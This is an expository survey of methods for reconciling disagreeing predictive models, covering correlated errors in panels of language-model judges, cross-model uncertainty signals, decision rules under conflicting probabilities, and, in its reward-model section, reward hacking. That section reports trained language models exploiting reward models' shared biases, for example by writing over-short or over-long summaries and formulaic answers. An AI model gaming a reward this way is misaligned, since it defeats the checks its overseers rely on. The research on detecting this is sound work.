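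Reconcile stopped after one to seven rounds, although the bound allowed between 344 and 5,256. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly every run, and the median error fell on every dataset. The bound is loose because it assumes that every round makes the smallest possible improvement, which is 0.000125 at these settings. The single correction in the example above makes an improvement of 0.009.

To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconciled a pair, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third model, and so on. The order affected the result. On the income data, one order gave a squared error of 0.146 and another gave 0.155. Across all datasets, the final model's Brier score was 0.012 better than that of a randomly chosen model and 0.032 better than that of a majority vote, but 0.130 worse than that of a simple average. Averaging is therefore probably the better choice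 if the only goal is the lowest Brier score.

They argue that reconciliation is useful because it tolerates bad models. When they replaced models with random predictors, a majority vote deteriorated after two or three replacements, while the reconciled model held up until no real models were left. They also prove that its Brier score can exceed the better original model's by at most 4ε + 3α. With their settings, this bound allows an increase of 0.95 in a score that cannot exceed 1, so the experiments support the claim much better than the theorem does.

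In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) reconciled 25 models on each of four datasets, using a variant of reconciliation that also pulls corrected predictions towards the models' original average. The rate at which pairs of models differed by more than 0.05 fell by 91% to 99.8%, with little change in accuracy. But the average gap between a prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar people fell by only 1% to 5%. They conclude that removing disagreement does not necessarily correct a bias that the models share.

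That measure is weak evidence for the conclusion because it uses absolute differences, which are not a proper score. If 30% of similar people have the outcome, a correct forecast of 30% has an average gap of 0.42, while a forecast of zero scores better, with a gap of 0.30. Majority voting, which rounds each model's prediction to yes or no before averaging, did better than reconciliation on this measure in all four datasets. The conclusion does follow from how the algorithm works. If both models give a 20% risk to a group in which 40% fall ill, they do not disagree, so Reconcile changes neither prediction.

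### Agreeing on what to do

*Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows that reconciliation can improve a model's Brier score and still lead to worse decisions. The table uses numbers that fit the paper's example. Two types of patient are equally common, and a doctor treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

| Model | Type 1 (never ill) | Type 2 (always ill) | Wrong decisions |
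|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 45% | 35% | Half |
| Second model | 55% | 45% | All |
| First model after Reconcile | 55% | 45% | All |
| Second model after ReDCal | 0% | 45% | Half |

Half of the patients are ill. The second model's average prediction is 50% and the first model's is 40%, so Reconcile raises the first model's predictions by 10 percentage points. The first model's Brier score improves from 0.3125 to 0.3025, but its predictions now lead to treating the healthy patients and not the ill ones.

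Du and colleagues' own algorithm, ReDCal, finds cases where the models recommend different actions. In the example, these are the type 1 patients. None of them is ill, so the second model's prediction is further off, and ReDCal lowers it to zero. Both models now recommend treating nobody. A second step then checks, for each action the corrected model recommends in the disputed group, whether the model's average prediction matches the outcomes. This prevents a correction from pushing the model towards a much worse action.

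Du and colleagues prove that ReDCal improves Brier scores and leaves disagreement about actions in only a small share of cases, while raising the decision loss (the harm from the chosen actions) by at most a small amount that the user can set. The user must specify the possible actions and their losses in advance. On ImageNet photographs and images of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced decision loss more than Reconcile, which sometimes increased it on test images, but Reconcile improved the Brier score more. The losses were random for the photographs and medically motivated with random noise for the skin lesions, so neither test used a real hospital's priorities.

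### Aumann's ideal case

Robert Aumann proved a more famous agreement theorem in 1976. It concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, possibly on different evidence. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the two numbers must be equal.

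Of the two doctors with separate tests, one says 80% and the other says 20%. If they share a prior and know how reliable both tests are, each can work out the other's test result from the stated probability alone, and both move to 50%. Real forecasters rarely share a prior or know each other's methods this well.

Even ideal agreement can leave evidence unused. Suppose two people each see a different flip of a fair coin and are asked whether the two flips match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once, although together they have enough information to know the answer.

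Roth and colleagues explain that two Bayesians with the same prior and the same data would agree immediately, but two machine learning models can share all their data and still disagree. Reconcile starts from this kind of disagreement. It does not require a common prior, or any prior, but both sides must accept the same outcomes as a test.

### What reconciliation cannot settle

The labelled cases must come from the population on which the models will be used. Suppose a hospital reconciles the models that predicted 0.7 and 0.3, so that both now predict 0.4, and then installs them at a clinic where 70% of such patients fall ill. The first model was right about these patients, and its disagreement with the second could have prompted someone to check. Now both models are wrong, and they no longer disagree. Other disagreements may appear only on the clinic's patients, and outcomes from the clinic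 are needed to settle them. For a ten-year risk of heart disease, complete outcomes are always at least partly out of date, because the patients entered the study ten years earlier.

The outcomes must also record what the user wants to predict, so dermatologists' opinions are unsuitable if the aim is to predict disease. The models must also disagree in the same way on many cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the general point that one validates a prediction method on sets of predictions, not individual ones. If one analyst gives a new peace treaty a 70% chance of lasting and another gives it 40%, there is no group of identical treaties in which to count failures. One could compare the analysts' records on earlier treaties they disagreed on, but they may reasonably dispute whether those treaties resemble this one.

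Even with unlimited repeated observations, agreement between models does not show that their probability for an individual case is right. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. We could not tell these worlds apart from any record of past weather. Two models that predict a 50% chance every day would agree and be calibrated in both worlds, but in the second world the true probability for each day is either 0% or 100%.

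Two models can also agree because neither has found a useful pattern. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies stacking, which trains k models and combines them by linear regression. If two teams do this independently with data from the same source, their expected squared disagreement is at most four times the improvement in squared error from doubling k. If doubling k improves the error by 0.001, the typical gap between the teams' predictions is at most about 0.06. But if nearly all the available models are useless and one rare model is perfect, both teams may see no improvement from doubling k and agree closely long before either finds the perfect model.

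Reconciled models will also still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is in the 1% on whom two such models disagree. They suggest asking a panel of experts to decide these cases, or using whichever prediction is more favourable to Kasey, since an institution can manage this for a few people. The 1% figure applies only to the population that supplied the labelled cases, so people like Kasey could be common at a clinic with different patients.

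## Agreement that is wrong: language models and reward models

Two models that make the same mistake agree, so their agreement is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. This matters especially for language models, because developers now use them to grade one another's answers, label data and check for harmful outputs, and often accept an answer once several models agree.

If two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%. When they agree, they are wrong only 1.2% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time, so the second model adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. If the error rates are p₁ and p₂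 and the errors have a correlation of r, the share of questions that both models get wrong is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With r = 0.5, the two models are both wrong on 5.5% of questions, and their agreement is wrong 6% of the time.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The effective number of votes in a panel is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. If M judges' errors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, their average error has variance σ²(1 + (M − 1)r)/M. The average error of N independent judges has variance σ²/N. The two variances are equal when

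N = M/(1 + (M − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.4 are worth 9/4.2, or about two independent votes. A hundred such judges would be worth 2.46, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/r = 2.5. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the exact variance of the average only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. For right-or-wrong answers, equal variance roughly means equal accuracy.

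### Different companies, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs, and rated 450 of those pairs by hand.

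Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. The models' résumé ratings also tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction.

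More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the researchers' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rises to 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points.

Part of this overlap may come from the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and an accurate model's few "mistakes" are more likely to include questions with a faulty answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question where the key was B but all four models tested answered D. The paper also compared GPT-4.1 with a Claude Haiku model on 15 questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%), compared with the 31% expected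 from how often each model chose each option when wrong. Both were usually confident in these shared answers. The sample is small, but it suggests that a high confidence threshold would not remove shared mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also tested using one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because their wrong answers were marked correct when the judging model had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers were marked wrong when the judging model had made a mistake.

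### Panels of model judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors were among nine models used as judges. The models came from seven companies and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the tests came from ChaosNLI, and for these the label that most human annotators chose counted as correct. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. In a separate test, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses. Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same patterns of error.

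| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

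Ambiguity in the examples cannot explain most of the correlation. People disagreed about many of them, so some of these "wrong" answers may be defensible. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

Changing the voting rule hardly helped. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid and Skene's algorithm, which assumes that judges make independent errors, lowered it to 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46.

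Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three ChaosNLI tests. This comparison somewhat favors people, because their own majority defines the right answer. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) has a similar difficulty. Three language models diagnosed students' mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. The models' kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the label that two human raters had settled on. Before settling their differences, the raters had a kappa of about 0.59 with each other. The models agreed with the human label about as well as the raters first agreed with each other, so the models' much higher agreement with one another probably reflects shared habits rather than extra accuracy.

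Using models from different companies does not reliably fix this. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online products. The error correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though it outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, because the best judges made mistakes on the same questions.

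### When every model is wrong

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of judges err, which doesn't determine how often all the judges are wrong together. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the rate at which all models are wrong together limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of their answers, whether by voting or by choosing one model for each question.

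Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

The answer format also mattered. At least one model got each of 79 graduate-level science questions right in multiple-choice form, but all the models got the same 10 wrong when they had to write their own answers. With so many models choosing from a few options, one of them is likely to guess correctly, but one lucky guess does little to make the majority vote correct. A panel of five language models graded the written answers, so errors the graders shared may have affected the count of 10.

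Models can all be wrong without agreeing, however. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that models agree strongly on a wrong answer only if their errors concentrate on it. If no wrong answer gets more than half of the wrong votes, none can get more than half of all votes, so any majority answer must be right. In the paper's tests, though, when the most common answer was wrong, it typically received two-thirds to three-quarters of the wrong votes.

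A different kind of evidence can help even if the effective number of votes stays the same. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) studied panels of models that judge computer code and replaced one vote with a signal from another source, such as the result of running the code's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions with a one-vote margin, which a single changed vote can reverse. Accuracy on all other decisions stayed the same, so this substitution cannot correct a unanimous mistake.

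*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies cases where all eight candidate answers to a question agree, using three medical benchmarks. This happened on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of them. Showing it retrieved documents with evidence against its answer overturned 14% to 27% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones. Since correct answers are much more common, roughly as many correct answers as wrong ones may change. A change is therefore a reason to check the answer, but it doesn't show that the original was wrong.

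### What a second model can expose

A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see whether its answers match. This fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a comparison with other models. They calculate two quantities:

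- A is one minus the average similarity between a model's own answers.
- T is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models.

The difference, T − A, measures how much more the model's answers differ from the group's than from each other. Suppose one model always gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. In a group of five that includes this model, two give 1942 and three give 1941, the correct year. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers 0, A is 0 and T is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If all five gave 1942, A and T would both be 0.

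Hamidieh and colleagues tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including factual questions, mathematics, translation and summarization. They calculated A from ten answers by one model and T from two answers by each of the five, so that both measures used ten answers per question. T separated wrong answers from right ones better than A did, and was a better guide to which answers to withhold. Among the 5% of cases where a model was most consistent, T − A was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference faded as models became less consistent.

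*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a method that takes less computation, in which the second model only reads the first model's answer. If the second model gives the answer's n tokens (words or pieces of words) probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its surprise is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). This is 1 if the second model gave every token probability 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. The paper compares this measure with the entropy of the first model's predictions.

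On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher surprise than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time on average. The same figure for the model's own entropy was 59%, and chance would give 50%. The table gives this measure for some of the pairs.

| Questions | Answering model | Second model | Own entropy | Second model's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
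| MMLU | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 50% | 90% |
| MMLU | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 65% | 82% |
| School mathematics | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 56% | 65% |
| Trivia, with a text to consult | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 86% | 77% |

The second model helped most where the answering model's own entropy carried little information. On the trivia questions, Llama's entropy already identified most of its mistakes, and Qwen's surprise was a worse guide. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two works better than measuring its surprise, but it takes 10 to 100 times as much computation, according to Gorbett and Jana.

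Neither method can expose a mistake that all the models share. Gorbett and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are when 15 open models judge whether claims are true. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. When they compared two models' probes, the less accurate probe also accepted about 60% of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted, so disagreement exposed only about 40% of them.

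Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, that share rose slightly. This is because lowering the correlation does not change the term p₁p₂ in the formula at the start of this section, and that term made up about half of the shared errors. A more accurate second model can therefore be more useful than one from a different family.

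Some shared errors are detectable without labels. A model that accepts both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that typical pairs of models both accepted were false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

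Most of the models in these studies are small, though Hamidieh and colleagues also report an improvement for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on factual questions. But if more accurate models share more of their mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, comparing a strong model's answers with another model's may reveal a smaller fraction of its errors.

### Questions with several answers, or too little detail

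A language model's answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested this with 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer. The second has more than one, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, for example by replacing a name with a vague phrase, so the right response is to ask for clarification.

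A model that can name both factions may give each one as its answer half the time. Its answers then have an entropy of 0.69, the same as if they were split evenly between a right answer and a wrong one. With N equally good answers, the entropy is log N, so it rises with the number of right answers the model can give.

The models' responses to vague questions almost never included a request for clarification. The models usually gave consistent answers based on one interpretation, so they appeared more certain than when they gave wrong answers to clear questions.

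The paper compared 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, using a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting the worst answers first. The best measure scored 0.64 on questions with a single right answer, but 0.43 on questions with several. On a mix of vague and single-answer questions, the best score was 0.45. Asking models to state their confidence did well on single-answer questions (0.61) but worst on questions with several answers (0.26). A smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern.

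Adding a second model may not solve either problem. Two models may disagree because each gives a different faction's answer, or agree because their answers depend on the same unstated assumption about a vague question. Hamidieh and colleagues found cross-model disagreement most informative on tasks with one correct answer.

### Scores that training can exploit

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers train it on pairs of responses for which people have chosen the better one. If two scores differ by d, the predicted probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), or 73% when d = 1. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses, or they use best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates several responses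 and only the highest-scoring one is kept.

Both methods produce a distribution shift. The reward model learned from ordinary responses but now scores responses selected for their high scores. A response can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it. If all candidate responses are equally good and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of two responses is overrated by 0.56 on average, and the highest-scoring of 16 by 1.77. With enough optimization, the score can keep rising while response quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

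In 2023, two research groups tested whether ensembles of reward models reduce this problem. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows all three applied to invented scores, with half the variance subtracted in the third.

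| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Poor, overrated by one copy | 3, 3, 3, 3, 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Poor, overrated by every copy | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average ranks the response that one copy overrates above the good response, but the other two rules do not. All three rank the response that every copy overrates above the good one.

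Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model as the standard of true quality. It also provided the training labels, and in some experiments they reversed 25% of these to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Using the ensemble's lowest score, or its average score minus the variance, prevented overoptimization. The average alone did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

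These experiments could not detect flaws in the larger reward model, because its scores counted as the truth. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at errors that all members share. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into a reward model five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

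The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. On one summarization task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses for a summarization or assistant task, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased their disagreement. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both worked better than single reward models.

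Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. The reward models in the ensemble had similar biases, so they did not disagree enough about these responses to lower their scores.

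### What the scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the error that all scorers share from the error that belongs to each one. In a simple version of their model, scorer j gives a response the score q + c + uⱼ, where q is its true quality, c is the shared error and uⱼ is the scorer's own error. If these errors are independent and there are J scorers, then

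variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) Var(u)

Disagreement among scorers does not depend on the error they share. If five scorers each have an individual error variance of 1 and no shared error, their disagreement is 0.8 and their average has an error variance of 0.2. Adding a shared error with a variance of 1 leaves the disagreement at 0.8 but raises the error variance of the average to 1.2.

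Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared error. If five scorers all give a response 8, it could deserve 8, or it could deserve 5 and every scorer overrates it by 3. Adding scorers with the same bias would not distinguish these cases, and optimization can still exploit the shared error however many scorers there are.

In a small test, five scorers each rated 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than using a single scorer. Perfect selection would have given about 37%. No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty for disagreement, was clearly better than the average. The language model that wrote the answers was weak, so the test is weak evidence about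 stronger systems.

Measuring the shared error requires an outside check on quality, such as a known answer. If the check is another model, its random errors can't be distinguished from errors the scorers share. Afrin and Shihab show how two checks can correct for this if their errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors. This independence is hard to establish for two language models. Two reward models they used as checks had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there is no known answer to show which of them is right.

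## Choosing an action when sources give different probabilities

A homeowner can pay 20 to protect her house against a flood that would otherwise cost her 100. One expert puts the chance of a flood this year at 2% and another puts it at 30%. She has to decide before the rainy season, but she has no outcomes to test their estimates against, does not know how much evidence they share, and has no reason to trust one expert more than the other.

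If protection costs 20 and a flood would cause a loss of 100, protection is worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 20%, because the expected loss without it is then more than 20. One estimate is above this threshold and the other is below it, so they lead to different decisions.

### When disagreement makes no difference

If the experts had said 2% and 10%, the expected loss without protection would be 2 or 10, so she should not pay 20. If they had said 25% and 60%, she should pay, even though these estimates are further apart than the original pair. When both estimates are on the same side of the threshold, every rule in this section gives the same answer, so it makes sense to work out the threshold before deciding how to combine the estimates.

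This shortcut assumes that the right probability lies between the estimates. That may be false if the experts have separate evidence, like the two doctors with independent tests. If 5% of similar houses flood in a typical year and each expert's evidence on its own raises the estimate to 15%, the combined probability is 37%, so she should buy protection.

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) describes a more extreme case. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, see only their own ball, and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Each person then states the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball says 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. Mongin concludes that an observer need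 not accept a probability judgment just because everyone consulted shares it.

### Four rules for one choice

With estimates of 2% and 30%, two of four well-known rules lead to one action and two lead to the other. The table shows each rule's score for both actions. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Protect | Do not protect | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility: average expected loss | 20 | 16 | Do not protect |
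| Maxmin expected utility: largest expected loss | 20 | 30 | Protect |
| Minimax regret: largest regret | 18 | 10 | Do not protect |
| Smooth ambiguity: average squared expected loss | 400 | 452 | Protect |

Calculating expected utility requires a single probability. The equal-weight average of the estimates is 16%, so going without protection has an expected loss of 16. The homeowner can still be cautious about large losses under this rule. If a flood would ruin her, she can count it as a loss of 130 instead of 100, which raises the expected loss to 20.8 and makes protection worthwhile. But she would be equally cautious if both experts had said 16%.

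The main argument for expected utility is that it keeps choices consistent. Suppose one ticket costs 10 and pays 100 if there is a flood, and another costs 80 and pays 100 if there is no flood. Buying both guarantees a profit of 10. At any single flood probability, the tickets' values add up to 100, so at least one is worth more than its price. At 16%, for example, they are worth 16 and 84, so the homeowner buys both. Someone who judges each ticket by its worst probability values them at 2 and 70, and refuses both if a seller offers them separately.

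The main argument against averaging the experts' probabilities is that the average doesn't show how much they disagree. The average also depends on how much weight each expert gets. If the second expert deserves more than 64% of the weight, the average rises above 20% and the decision-maker should buy protection.

Maxmin expected utility evaluates each action using the probability that gives it the worst expected outcome. Going without protection then has an expected loss of 30, compared with 20 for protection. The rule guarantees that her expected loss is no more than 20, whichever expert is right. But only the most pessimistic estimate affects her choice, so she would still buy protection if nine more experts all said 2%. Consulting more sources can only raise the worst estimate or leave it unchanged, so following this rule with a large panel tends to make her more cautious, even if most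 of its members see little danger.

One way to moderate maxmin is to apply it to a range of weighted averages of the experts' estimates instead of to the estimates themselves. If the second expert's weight is between 30% and 70%, the probability of a flood ranges from 10.4% to 21.6%, and she buys protection. If the weight is between 40% and 60%, the probability ranges from 13.2% to 18.8%, and she does not. Her decision depends on the range of weights, and neither the experts nor the rule provides a way to choose it.

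*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (Yang, 2024) gives a reason to use a range of weights. Yang starts by requiring that pooling and updating give the same result in either order, as they do with the logarithmic pool. With two conditions about respecting unanimous experts, this requirement forces the decision-maker to follow one expert in every case. If the requirement applies only when the experts agreed in advance on how likely the evidence was, the result is a linear pool. A still weaker version, which allows extra caution when the decision-maker sees only the updated probabilities, leads the decision-maker to use the worst case over a set of weights.

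Yang motivates this caution with an example. After a patient takes a medical test, Alice puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90% and Bob puts it at 80%. Someone who hears only these numbers cannot tell whether the test result was good news, or whether Alice would have said 90% whatever the result. There would be less reason for caution if that person also knew what each expert would have said after the opposite result.

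Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available at each probability. If the chance is 30%, going without protection costs an expected 30 when she could have paid 20, a regret of 10. If the chance is 2%, protection costs 20 when she could have expected to lose only 2, a regret of 18. Going without protection has the smaller maximum regret, so she does that. Unlike maxmin, this rule also penalizes buying unnecessary protection.

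For this kind of choice, minimax regret amounts to comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. If the lowest and highest estimates are on opposite sides of 20%, the largest regret without protection is 100(p_high − 0.2) and the largest regret with it is 100(0.2 − p_low). The first is smaller exactly when (p_low + p_high)/2 is below 0.2. With two experts, minimax regret therefore always gives the same choice as an equal-weight average. With more experts, it may not. If nine say 10% and one says 40%, the average is 13%, which is below the threshold, but the midpoint is 25%, which is above it.

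A serious objection to minimax regret is that adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose an insurer also offers a policy that costs 26 and pays 150 after a flood. Its expected net cost is 25 if the chance of a flood is 2%, and 11 if the chance is 30%.

| Action | Regret at 2% | Regret at 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Protection | 18 | 9 | 18 |
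| Insurance policy | 23 | 0 | 23 |

She now buys protection instead of going without it, although she rejects the new policy and has learned nothing about floods.

The fourth rule is an example of the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005. It calculates the expected loss according to each expert, applies a curve that gives large losses more than proportional weight, and averages the results. Squaring the expected losses gives (2² + 30²)/2 = 452 without protection and 20² = 400 with it, so she buys protection. The 452 is the square of the average expected loss, 16² = 256, plus 196 for the spread between the experts. If the experts had said 10% and 22%, the average would still be 16%, but the result without protection would be 292, which is below 400, so she would not buy it.

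This rule uses every estimate. If nine experts say 2% and one says 30%, the score without protection falls to 94, so she goes without protection. But she has to choose the curve. Raising the losses to the power of 1.5 instead of 2 gives scores of about 84 without protection and 89 with it, which reverses the original decision. The power reflects how much she dislikes conflicting estimates, and evidence about floods cannot determine it.

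### What it is worth to find out who is right

If someone who averages the experts' probabilities has to decide immediately, estimates of 2% and 30% lead her to the same decision as two estimates of 16%. The disagreement matters if she can gather information first. Suppose one of the experts is right, with an equal chance for each, and a survey of the local drains would show which. If the answer is 2%, she goes without protection and expects to lose 2. If it is 30%, she buys protection for 20. Her expected cost before the survey is therefore (2 + 20)/2 = 11 instead of 16, so the survey is worth up to 5. If both experts had said 16%, learning which was right would be worth nothing.

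A less reliable survey is worth less. If it identifies the right expert 80% of the time, it is worth 2.2. If it does so less than 64% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even a result favoring the second expert would leave the probability below 20%.

Knowing in advance whether the flood will happen would be worth 12.8, because she would pay 20 only in the 16% of cases with a flood, an average of 3.2. Learning which expert is right accounts for only 5 of the 12.8. The other 7.8 comes from removing the uncertainty that remains even when the right probability is known.

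*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* objects that expected utility cannot make a choice depend on the spread of the estimates. But it can when one of the options is to gather more information, as in the survey example. Maxmin does worse in that example, because under it the homeowner would pay nothing for the survey. If the second expert is right, she pays 20 with or without the survey, so having it does not improve her worst case.

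The value of 5 depends on the assumption that one of the experts is right. If each expert has different evidence, both estimates may be wrong, and sharing the evidence would be more useful than choosing between the estimates. If the estimates come from two copies of a neural network that differ only in their random starting points, there may be no fact for a survey to discover about which copy is right.

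### Letting the stakes set the range

Someone who could easily afford to lose 100 may be willing to rely on a best guess, while someone who would lose her home may want a decision that also holds up if the guess is wrong. In the confidence approach, which Brian Hill proposed and Richard Bradley, Joe Roussos and others have developed, higher stakes call for a wider range of probabilities. It has four steps:

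1. Start with a best estimate and build wider and wider ranges around it. Confidence that a range contains the right probability cannot fall as the range gets wider.
2. Group the ranges into levels, such as low, medium and high confidence.
3. Rate the stakes of the decision, and use a rule chosen in advance to decide what level of confidence they require.
4. Take the narrowest range at that level and apply a rule such as maxmin to it.

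The homeowner might use a probability of 16% for a minor decision, a range of 10% to 22% for a more important one, and a range of 2% to 30% for one that could ruin her. With maxmin, she would buy protection only in the last two cases.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* applies this approach to hurricane insurance. Insurers buy forecasts from specialist firms such as Risk Management Solutions, which combines 13 models. Some of these models rest on incompatible explanations of why the Atlantic had relatively few hurricanes in the 1970s and 1980s. Quiet years could return if the cause was a natural cycle, but there is no such cycle to expect if it was mainly volcanic particles in the air.

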